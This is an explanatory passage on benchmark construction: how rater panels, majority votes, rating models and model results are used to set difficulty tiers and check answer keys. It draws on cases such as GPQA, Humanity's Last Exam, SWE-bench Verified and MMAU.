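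Most of the models reached about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per item. Additional comparisons did little for judges that were poor to begin with. Xiong and colleagues cite similar numbers for human judges, mostly from studies of how consistent the resulting scale was. For 500 items, 10 comparisons per item would take 2,500 judgements, since each judgement covers two items. Three ratings per item would take 1,500 judgements, and comparing every possible pair would take 124,750.

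Bradley–Terry scores rank items but don't sort them into tiers. *SynthRL* (2025) used the scores to divide benchmarks into easy, medium and hard subsets. Someone has to choose the cut-offs, and even a set of uniformly difficult questions can be split into thirds labelled easy, medium and hard. Including some items with known human solve rates would give the tiers a fixed meaning.

Builders can also keep only the comparisons on which all the judges agree. Thukral, Pandey and colleagues (2019) did this in *DiffQue* to test a program that predicts which of two online questions is harder. Three experts compared pairs of questions about Java programming or mathematics, and either chose the harder question or marked the pair as difficult to predict. To get 300 unanimous pairs for each of four datasets, the experts had to judge 356, 350, 362 and 358 pairs.

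The final test thus contains only the 1,200 of 1,426 pairs on which the experts were unanimous, and leaves out the 16% they found hardest to judge. DiffQue's average score on the unanimous pairs was about 73%. If that score were its accuracy, and it got half of the discarded pairs right by chance, its accuracy on all 1,426 pairs would be about 69%.

Requiring unanimity would do more damage to three-tier labels, because raters can confuse a medium item with an easy or a hard one. Suppose that each rater calls a typical easy item easy 90% of the time and medium 10% of the time. Three raters will agree on it 73% of the time. If each rater calls a typical medium item medium 60% of the time, and easy or hard 20% of the time each, three raters will agree on it only 23% of the time. The builder would lose most of the medium tier, and the medium items that remained would not be typical.

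### Estimating raters and items together

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that instead estimates each rater's habits from the votes. They developed it for doctors' diagnoses, but it applies to any set of categories, including difficulty tiers. It assumes that each item has one true tier and describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true tier.

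The method starts from the majority labels and uses them to make a first estimate of each rater's matrix. It then repeats two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out in full:

1. For each item, calculate the probability of each tier. The probability of tier k is proportional to πₖ, the share of all items in tier k, multiplied by each rater's chance of casting the vote he or she cast if k were the true tier.
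2. Use these probabilities to recalculate the shares πₖ and every rater's confusion matrix.

In this example of the first step, an item belongs to one of two tiers, easy or hard, each containing half the items. Rater A labels 90% of items correctly in both tiers. Raters B and C are lenient and call 90% of easy items easy, but also 60% of hard ones. A votes hard, while B and C vote easy. Multiplying each tier's share of items by the probabilities of the three votes gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.162 for hard and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405 for easy. The chance that the item is hard is 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.0405) = 80%, although the majority voted easy. B and C call most items easy, so their easy votes are weak evidence.

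In the second step, this item counts as 0.8 of a hard item and 0.2 of an easy one in each rater's record. A's estimated accuracy on hard items goes up slightly, and B's and C's go down. The computer repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The starting point matters because a reversed solution, with the tiers swapped and the good raters treated as bad ones, usually fits the votes just as well. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* that starting from the majority vote makes this outcome very unlikely unless most of the labels are wrong.

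Later rating models also allow items to differ. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) combined Dawid and Skene's approach with item response theory and compared 18 versions. A plain majority vote is equivalent to the simplest version, in which all raters are equally accurate and all items are equally easy to label. In these models, "item difficulty" means how hard it is to give the item the right label. If the labels are difficulty tiers, a simple question on the border between easy and medium can have a high item difficulty.

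If the votes are attempts at the questions, the same parameter describes the difficulty of the question itself. Suppose one of three validators solves question X and one of three others solves question Y, so both count as hard under a majority rule. The validators for X are strong, with an ability of 1 on the scale of the item response curve, and those for Y are weak, with an ability of −1. With discrimination fixed at 1 and no guessing, the best estimate of difficulty is 1.69 for X and −0.31 for Y. A validator of average ability, 0, would have a 16% chance of solving X and a 58% chance of solving Y. Three attempts are too few to make either estimate reliable, but adjusting for validators' ability is worthwhile whenever different people attempt different questions.

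### When rating models beat a majority

Testing these methods requires items whose true labels are known. Questions rated for difficulty rarely have a known true tier, so most of the evidence comes from other labelling tasks or from simulations.

The Dawid–Skene method improves most on a majority vote when raters have different habits. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that it recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than a majority vote in a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, whose votes are wrong more often than right. It rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators made one kind of mistake more often than the other. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), mixing strict and lenient raters in simulated panels made the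 majority vote less accurate but had little effect on Dawid–Skene. These results are encouraging because difficulty raters may well differ in strictness, but simulated raters follow simpler rules than people do.

Results with real annotators are less impressive. Wullschleger and colleagues compared several methods on six sets of labelled images, music and text. Item response models gave the most accurate labels on four of the six, but by small margins. On a set of photographs of similar-looking animals, they beat the majority vote whatever the number of raters per item. In a set with about 51 labels per image, the majority vote was right 99.2% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2023) cites earlier work in which many advanced methods did no better than a majority vote when items had plenty of labels.

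Wullschleger and colleagues also tested whether their models could estimate difficulty without the true labels, by comparing the estimates with those from models given the labels. The two sets usually agreed well on annotators' ability but less consistently on item difficulty, and agreement was worse still on discrimination and guessing. A builder should therefore be more willing to use such a model to identify careless raters than to publish its difficulty scores.

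Real raters also violate the models' assumptions. Burrell and Schoenebeck examined seven sets of yes-or-no labels and found strong evidence in all of them against the assumption that a worker has one fixed accuracy. In a task about bird photographs, the typical worker's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between pictures with the bird and pictures without it. Confusion matrices allow accuracy to vary by category, but the standard Dawid–Skene method still treats all items in a category as equally easy to label. Han and colleagues tested that assumption on about 4,000 dental X-rays, each rated by five dentists. Dawid–Skene predicted more split votes than the dentists produced, and adding item difficulty to the model largely corrected this. On a second set, rated by online workers, none of the 18 model versions reproduced the pattern of votes.

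For most benchmarks, whether a rating model is worth the extra work depends on the amount of data. A confusion matrix for three tiers has six independent numbers per rater, and 20 ratings from one person provide little evidence for any of them. If each rater has labelled hundreds of items that others also labelled, a rating model is a sensible check on the majority vote. It can't correct an error that all the raters share, because it is fitted only to their votes.

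### What agreement figures mean

Builders often report how well their raters agreed. The raw percentage can be misleading because people who choose at random also agree sometimes. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa, for two raters, use the formula

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often the raters use each label. As in the QuALITY figures, 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger panels.

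Suppose two raters agree on 84% of items. If both use the three tiers equally often, chance agreement is 33% and κ is 0.76. If both call 90% of items medium, 5% easy and 5% hard, chance agreement is 81.5% and κ is 0.14. *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls this the prevalence paradox. In an extreme case from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a chatbot explicitly mentioned a relationship with the user, yet alpha was 0.101. When raters call most of a benchmark's items medium, a low κ may partly reflect that imbalance. Builders should publish the full table of ratings so that readers can check whether it does.

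Even so, agreement on difficulty is often low. In *JUDGEBERT*, annotators gave the same simplicity rating 57% of the time, with an alpha of 0.18. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, two panels of six examiners each rated two tests. Kappa for difficulty ranged from 0.03 to 0.47, and in all four cases it was lower than the same panel's kappa for question relevance.

A detailed rubric can produce much better agreement. For *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on writing formal specifications of software, two annotators independently sorted 50 specifications into three tiers. Their kappa was 0.8, or 0.85 when disagreements between adjacent tiers were penalised less than those between opposite tiers. The rubric sorted items by the specification-language features they used, so the annotators were largely checking for the same visible features. They were also close collaborators, as the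 paper acknowledges. Their agreement shows that they applied the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show whether the advanced items are harder.

Low agreement is most damaging when the panel is small. If we take κ as a rough estimate of one rater's reliability, R, the Spearman–Brown formula, nR / (1 + (n − 1)R), gives the reliability of an average over n raters. With R at 0.10, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.25, which means it is mostly noise, while the average of 25 raters has a reliability of 0.74.

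Even a large panel can be consistently wrong. *Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method* describes 49 physicians who rated the difficulty and relevance of 203 questions from a Canadian medical exam. Agreement between raters on difficulty was low, with a kappa of 0.10. The researchers combined the ratings into a predicted solve rate for each question and compared it with candidates' results. The correlation was 0.22 when the raters had seen the correct answers and 0.05 when they had not. Most questions had solve rates between 70% and 100%, which made them hard to tell apart. But with about 25 raters in each condition, noise in the individual ratings is unlikely to be the main reason for such low correlations. The physicians as a group were probably poor at predicting which questions candidates would get wrong, and more votes of the same kind would not have helped.

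## What a majority vote says about the correct answer

Many benchmark builders also use a panel's votes to set or check the answer key. An error in the key does more damage than a wrong difficulty label, because a mislabeled item can still be scored correctly. A wrong key denies a point to every model that answers correctly and gives one to any model that repeats the panel's mistake.

### The jury theorem

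In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the usual argument for trusting a majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each validator has the same probability p of choosing the right one, and their mistakes are independent. If p is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than a single validator. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if p is above 50% and zero if p is below 50%. With three validators, the chance of a correct majority is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

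| Accuracy of each validator | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

A benchmark builder rarely knows which row applies. Validators who are right 80% of the time across a benchmark may be right only 40% of the time on its hardest items. On those items, a bigger panel makes the answer key less accurate.

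Multiple-choice questions complicate this, because people who get a question wrong may not choose the same wrong option. Suppose validators are right 40% of the time and choose each of the three wrong options 20% of the time. A panel of three then has a correct majority 35% of the time, a wrong one 31% of the time and no majority 34% of the time. If the builder drops the questions without a majority, 53% of the remaining keys are right. If everyone who is wrong chooses the same option instead, every panel has a majority and 65% of the keys are wrong. Agreement is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct only when people who are wrong are unlikely to pick the same option.

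### Shared mistakes

People who learned from the same textbooks, or who find the same misleading web page, tend to be wrong in the same way. Suppose validators are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contain a trap. Their average accuracy is 80%, but a majority of three is right 81.5% of the time, compared with 90% if they were 80% accurate on every item. A majority of five is right 81.1% of the time, and larger panels approach 80%. About 97% of the wrong answers from the panel of three are on items with a trap.

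Benchmark builders who want hard questions are especially likely to collect ones whose obvious answer is wrong. These questions test expertise very well if the answer key is right. But if most of the panel chooses the obvious answer, the one validator who knows better is outvoted. Asking validators to explain their answers helps, because a builder can then check a lone dissenter's reasons before accepting the majority's answer.

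### QuALITY's answer key

QuALITY's answer key comes from a majority vote among the question writer and three or five workers who had read the whole text without a time limit. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half the votes went to one option and most of the workers called the question clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) passed. The majority answer differed from the writer's on 274 questions, or about 4%.

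The rules for paying and removing workers discouraged careless answers, but they could also discourage justified dissent. Workers earned a $0.50 bonus for each question on which both their answer and their verdict on the question's clarity matched the majority, so a worker who spotted an ambiguity that the others had missed lost the bonus. The researchers also removed workers whose accuracy fell below 75% in any round.

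When new panels of three answered 367 of the questions, their majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of the EASY questions (those not labelled HARD) and 89.1% of the HARD ones. These percentages are consistent with 6 mismatches among 202 EASY questions and 18 among 165 HARD questions.

Difficulty alone could explain the gap. If every key is right and the readers err independently, the jury formula implies that a single reader is right about 90% of the time on EASY questions and 80% on HARD ones. That is plausible, since most of the workers who had 45 seconds had already answered the HARD questions incorrectly. At the other extreme, if the new majority was always right, 11% of the HARD keys and 3% of the EASY keys are wrong.

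The agreement rates can't show where the truth lies between these extremes. Workers called HARD questions clear 92.8% of the time and EASY ones 95.1%. That difference is much smaller than the gap in agreement, so ambiguity that workers noticed probably explains only part of the gap. Rereading the 24 mismatched questions against the text would settle the matter better than further statistics.

### Expert agreement on GPQA

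Before any filtering, two experts answered each GPQA question and chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. David Rein concludes that up to 35% of those questions could contain mistakes. Experts also get sound questions wrong, so GPQA's builders read all of the experts' comments. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 65% + 35%/4, or about 74%. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead describe the 74% as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

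Agreement can also make questions look better than they are, because an expert may choose the keyed answer for a wrong reason. Rein guesses that this is rare but has not measured it. Experts can also agree on the answer to a question that contains a mistake. Rein describes a quantum computing question that misused a term and had an error in a formula. The first expert accepted the writer's answer and praised the question, and only the second pointed out the misused term. Despite the mistakes, a physicist who wrote to Rein after the release could tell which option was meant to be correct.

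Many evaluators use only the Diamond subset, 198 questions with stronger expert agreement. Accounts differ on how the builders chose them. According to Rein, either both experts had to answer correctly, or one had to answer correctly and the other had to have made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Zollicoffer and colleagues write that both experts had to be right and most non-experts wrong. Under Rein's version, only one expert independently gave the answer marked correct for some questions.

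The second expert helps less if experts share the question writers' misconceptions. Suppose 74% of the original questions are sound and experts answer 80% of those correctly. On the other 26%, they match the key only by chance, a quarter of the time. Overall agreement is then 66%, close to the real figure, and only 3% of the questions on which both experts match the key are defective. Now suppose experts share the writers' misconceptions and match the key on 60% of the defective questions. To produce the same overall agreement, they would have to be right on about 67% of the sound ones, and 22% of the questions on which both match the key would be defective.

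Later evidence is closer to the lower figure. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts review Diamond and marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt. However, the new experts worked from the writers' explanations, which may have made them less likely to notice errors.

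Rein treats the share of sound questions as a ceiling, the highest score that can reflect scientific ability. If 26% of the full set contains mistakes, a rise from 50% to 70% shows better scientific ability, but a rise from 80% to 90% may show only that a model has got better at guessing the question writers' mistakes. He expects the ceiling for Diamond to be much higher. If the seven unreliable questions are the only bad ones, the ceiling is 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. The best score on *GPQA Diamond*, a results page that the model-testing company Vals AI last updated on September 1, 2026, is 95.45%, equivalent to missing nine questions. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases.

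### Why wrong keys collect among hard items

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items (5%) have wrong answer keys and the other 950 are sound. To get a hard subset, the builder keeps only items that a panel of people or models usually gets wrong. This filter keeps 20% of the sound items, because those are hard, and 90% of the items with wrong keys, because solvers who know the right answer don't match the key. The hard subset then contains 190 sound items and 45 with wrong keys, so 19% of its keys are wrong, nearly four times the original rate.

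The problem gets worse as solvers improve. The table changes only the share of sound items that pass the filter.

| Sound items that pass | Sound items in hard subset | Wrong keys in hard subset | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 45 | 9% |
| 20% | 190 | 45 | 19% |
| 5% | 48 | 45 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 45 | 83% |

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, was especially prone to this effect because its builders accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, concluded that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions.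 Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own checks and found an error rate of 18%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, using experts' judgements and repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 items unchanged and repaired 1,143. They marked the other 689 as uncertain, because settling them would require rarer expertise, outside references or agreement that the experts could not reach. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong.

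Checking a small sample can badly underestimate how common errors are. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, initially had mathematicians review a random sample a second time, and they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Reading an author's solution takes far less time than solving such a problem from scratch, but a reviewer who follows the author's reasoning may repeat the author's mistake.

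### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to write a fix, which hidden tests from the original project check. These tests serve as the answer key, so there are no written answers to vote on. The tests can reject a correct fix only because it uses a different name for a function.

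OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. They then gave each task two grades from 0 to 3, one for how vague the description was and one for how likely the task's tests were to reject valid fixes. A grade of 2 or 3 counted as severe.

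The developers also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. If a description was too vague to act on, the developers were to assume that someone had clarified the requirements, so the difficulty ratings measure the work of fixing the code separately from flaws in the task.

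OpenAI used the highest of the three developers' severity grades, so one developer's severe objection was enough to remove a task. At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other major problems.

An invented example shows how this rule differs from a majority vote. Suppose half of the tasks are faulty, and each developer independently objects to 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones.

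| | One objection removes a task | Two objections remove a task |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks removed | 49% | 10% |
| Faulty tasks kept | 6% | 35% |
| Faulty share of the tasks kept | 11% | 28% |
| All tasks removed | 71% | 38% |

The single-objection rule removes many good tasks but leaves a cleaner set, which suits a benchmark builder who has more tasks than needed. It removes 71% of tasks when only half are faulty, so the 68.3% that OpenAI removed is not an estimate of the share of SWE-bench tasks that were faulty. OpenAI says the filter is likely to be "overzealous".

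The filter also changed the mix of difficulties. OpenAI included as many of the surviving tasks rated above an hour as it could, then filled the remaining places at random. Of the final 500 tasks, 196 were rated under 15 minutes and 45 above an hour. Judging from OpenAI's figures, about 12% of the longer tasks survived the review, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Longer tasks may have more faults, or reviewers may find more to object to in them.

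GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The shift toward shorter tasks explains part of the increase, but models' average scores also rose within individual difficulty bands, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

By early 2026, the best models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 26 the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had various faults. In one task, the tests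 import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so many valid fixes fail.

All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 review without a severe objection from any of the three developers. The instructions had warned about this problem, names that appear in the original fix but not in the description. But the developers could see the original fix when they judged the tests, which may have made it harder for them to imagine other solutions. Giving each reviewer a veto doesn't help if they all miss the same flaw.

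The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark but 59% of those o3 struggled with. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% without prior knowledge of the answers. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions, which showed that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. High scores on SWE-bench Verified therefore partly reflect memory.

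OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. The company judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken and withdrew its recommendation. In one task described by The Decoder, the instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

### Finding faulty items from models' answers

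Most benchmark builders can't afford to have six engineers review every task. Statistical methods can narrow down which tasks to review by using the record of which models answered each one correctly.

Truong and colleagues use an item's correlation with the total score and two statistics based on pairs of items. If the total score sums up a model's ability, models that solve one item should be more likely to solve any other. The first pairwise statistic is the item's average correlation with the other items, and the second compares how strongly the item is related to the others with what chance would produce. For pairs of items they use the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right or wrong answer as a coarse measurement of a continuous quantity and estimates how closely the two underlying quantities are related. Experts then review the items with the lowest values.

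Reviewers checked the 50 items that the method ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where it did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had already marked 88 of 997 items as invalid, and the method led an expert to 16 more. Some of the flaws were in the scoring, such as a program that accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. A high success rate among the first 50 doesn't show how many bad items remain, and no single statistic flagged all the bad items in GSM8K.

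Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so a large group of similar models provides fewer independent votes than it has members.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the strongest models' answers to distinguish hard items from items with wrong answer keys. They add a parameter to the item response curve for its upper limit, the level it approaches at very high ability. They fit each item's curve twice, with this limit set to 1 and then to 0, and compare the fits. If an item is hard but its key is correct, the strongest models should usually solve it, and a limit of 1 fits better. If the key is wrong, models match it less often as they get stronger, and a limit of 0 fits better.

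Land and Bikel tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 judged the labels after weighing the opinions of several strong models, so the 95% measures agreement with other models rather than with human experts. A much simpler method, which ranked items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, did almost as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 mislabelled. Counting disagreement among all the models lowered this to 73.5%, because weaker models disagree with correct keys more often.

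Benchmark builders with only a few models can still use the models' errors to find wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both among the 25 such questions from a high-school exam. The other questions were difficult or depended on an image or another question.

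These methods are likely to miss an item if the strongest models give the same wrong answer as the key. But when a model matches known wrong keys unusually often, that can reveal a problem with the model. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score other models' responses, matched detected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that it had seen benchmark data in training or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

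### Questions without a single right answer

Some items have no single right answer for a panel to find. Land and Bikel found questions with duplicate options, questions whose answers depended on a convention, and pairs of responses that were about equally good. Reviewers working with Truong and colleagues found medical questions about what was "second most common", which can vary by place and year, and Thai exam questions whose answers depended on cultural norms.

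When a question asks what people would consider reasonable, their votes are what the benchmark's builder wants to measure, whereas on a question of fact the majority is evidence about the answer and may be wrong. *HEART-Bench* (2026) has questions of the first kind, which test whether models make decisions that fit a given character. Without seeing the key, three experts chose the response they considered most likely and most reasonable for the character. All three chose the keyed response on 157 of 176 items (89.2%), and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert compared the keyed response with the alternatives on those 19 items and upheld the key every time. The key is therefore a good record of what experts usually choose, but more than one response may have been reasonable on the items that split the vote.

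Scoring such items as right or wrong can also make a model look better than people. Suppose people agree completely on 80% of a benchmark's items and split 60–40 on the rest. A randomly chosen person will match the majority on 92% of the items on average. A model that always picks the more popular answer will score 100%, but this only shows that it can predict what most people choose.

A builder can remove these items, accept more than one answer, or give each answer credit in proportion to its share of the votes. Proportional credit requires a larger panel than most benchmarks use. Three people will split two to one 72% of the time if the population is divided 60–40, and 48% of the time if it is divided 80–20, so a single split vote is weak evidence of how the population is divided.

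## Checking human difficulty labels against model results

Benchmark builders can check whether human difficulty tiers match what models find difficult by running some models on the same items and comparing the tiers with the items each model solved. Researchers have reported relationships ranging from fairly clear, on competition mathematics, to almost nonexistent, on an audio benchmark where experts rated more than half the questions medium.

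### Ways to compare

The most direct way to compare human labels with model results is to cross-tabulate them. The builder sorts the items into easy, medium and hard by how many models solved each one, then counts the items in every combination of human tier and model tier. The builder has to compare the share of items whose tiers match with the share expected by chance. The matching share also depends on the cut-offs. If people call half the items medium but the model cut-offs put only a fifth in that tier, many items will have mismatched tiers even if people and models rank them identically.

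A rank correlation between human tier and model solve rate avoids that problem because it uses only the order of the items. But it reduces the relationship to one number, which can be near zero even when solve rate rises and then falls across the tiers.

The builder can also calculate each model's accuracy on the human-easy, human-medium and human-hard items. If the human tiers also reflect difficulty for models, accuracy falls from each tier to the next. This check requires no model tiers and works even with one model. It is worthless for tiers based on the same models' results, because sorting items that way guarantees the fall in accuracy.

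### MMAU, where the medium questions were the easiest

MMAU contains 10,000 multiple-choice questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Experts labelled 22% of the questions easy, 56% medium and 22% hard (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, *MMAU*, 2024). The experts were graduate students and industry practitioners with training in audio.

Sheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Think Smart, Not Hard*, wanted to train audio models to reason briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones, so they needed tiers that reflect difficulty for models. They ran four models on test-mini, a 1,000-question sample of MMAU, and relabelled each question by how many models solved it. Their accuracy figures imply that easy means three or four models, medium exactly two, and hard one or none. (On the new medium questions, for instance, the four accuracies add up to 200%, or two correct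 answers per question.)

| Experts' tier | Easy for models | Medium for models | Hard for models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97 | 68 | 93 | 258 |
| Medium | 338 | 91 | 81 | 510 |
| Hard | 92 | 55 | 85 | 232 |
| Total | 527 | 214 | 259 | 1,000 |

The counts come from the paper, and the agreement figures that follow are calculations from them. Only 97 + 91 + 85 = 273 questions kept their tier, an agreement of 27.3%. Chance agreement is the sum, over the tiers, of the experts' share multiplied by the models' share:

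0.258 × 0.527 + 0.510 × 0.214 + 0.232 × 0.259 = 0.305

The experts' labels matched the model results slightly less often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of −0.05. The cut-offs explain only part of the disagreement, because with these totals, 704 questions would have kept their tier if the rankings had matched perfectly.

Expert ratings and model results agree no better on the order of the questions. When both put two questions in different tiers, they agree on which is harder 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

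The experts' labels are still related to the models' results, but oddly, the models did best on the questions that the experts called medium. Of these 510 questions, 338 (66%) were easy for the models, compared with 38% of the expert-easy questions and 40% of the expert-hard ones. Gaps that large would almost never arise by chance in a sample of this size. The expert-easy and expert-hard questions have nearly the same spread of results. On average, 2.05 of the four models solved an expert-easy question, 2.76 an expert-medium one and 2.03 an expert-hard one. These averages don't depend on the cut-offs.

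The next table gives accuracy in per cent by expert tier and adds five models that Sakshi and colleagues ran on the full benchmark.

| Model | Questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Test-mini | 48.1 | 50.6 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Test-mini | 54.3 | 72.0 | 41.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | Test-mini | 50.4 | 75.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Test-mini | 52.3 | 77.6 | 55.6 |
| LAION-CLAP | Full set | 38.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
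| SALMONN | Full set | 20.3 | 39.3 | 30.6 |
| GAMA | Full set | 31.4 | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Full set | 50.6 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Full set | 57.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |

Accuracy falls at both steps for only one of the nine models, LAION-CLAP, and the first drop is small enough to be noise. Sheng and colleagues also trained twelve variants of Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni by different methods, and all twelve did best on the expert-medium questions.

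Only 91 of the 510 questions that experts rated medium were medium for the models, so a builder who used these labels to choose a medium-heavy mix would not have got one. The labels also did not predict which questions would separate models. For the four models on test-mini, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was widest on the expert-medium tier, at 27 points, compared with 6 on the easy tier and 14 on the hard. But for the five models on the full benchmark, the gap was narrowest on the medium tier, at 20 points, compared with 37 on easy and 29 on hard.

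### How far to trust the relabelling

Four models are too few to give any single question a reliable tier. If each has a 50% chance of solving a question, exactly two will solve it only 37.5% of the time, so most questions of medium difficulty end up in the easy or hard tier. Guessing also adds noise. Random answers score 26% on test-mini, and four models guessing with that accuracy would move a question out of the hard tier 28% of the time. Two of the four, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, share a basic design and probably make some of the same mistakes. Each model answered with one fixed random seed, so the labels don't average out its variation from run to run.

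Noise of this kind lowers agreement, but it should not make several hundred medium questions easier on average than several hundred easy ones. Faulty questions might have that effect if they are more common in the easy and hard tiers. Sheng and colleagues consider the questions and recordings in the original test-mini relatively poor. A version from May 2025 has better ones, and all four models scored 4 to 11 points higher on it. The relabelling uses the original version, so some of the expert-easy questions that the models failed may have been faulty.

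Answer length offers a little evidence that doesn't depend on the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 760 tokens (short pieces of text) per question on the expert-easy tier, 542 on the medium and 628 on the hard. Two of the other three models also wrote more on the easy questions than on the medium ones. If length roughly reflects how much work a question takes, wrong keys can't be the whole explanation, although unclear recordings could still be part of it.

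The experts' labels may have been poor measures of difficulty. According to Sakshi and colleagues, annotators had to give each question a difficulty level when they wrote it, and GPT-4 later added answer options to make the questions harder. If nobody revised the levels afterwards, they don't account for the added options, and a plausible wrong option can make an easy question hard.

Each type of audio also seems to have had only one expert writing questions and one reviewing them. If so, a question's tier reflects one or two opinions, and there were too few raters to outvote an unusual one.

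### Where the labels carry over

Human labels did better on *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. AI agents carry out these tasks in a simulated office with email, a bank and team chat. Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person. The paper calls a task easy for people if the estimate is under 30 minutes, medium if it is up to two hours and hard if it is longer. A task is easy for agents if the average partial score of five models is above 0.7, hard if it is below 0.3 and medium in between.

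Of the tasks that humans labeled hard, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those labeled medium and 44.4% of those labeled easy, so the labels put the three groups in the right order. But only 11.1% of the tasks labeled easy were easy for agents.

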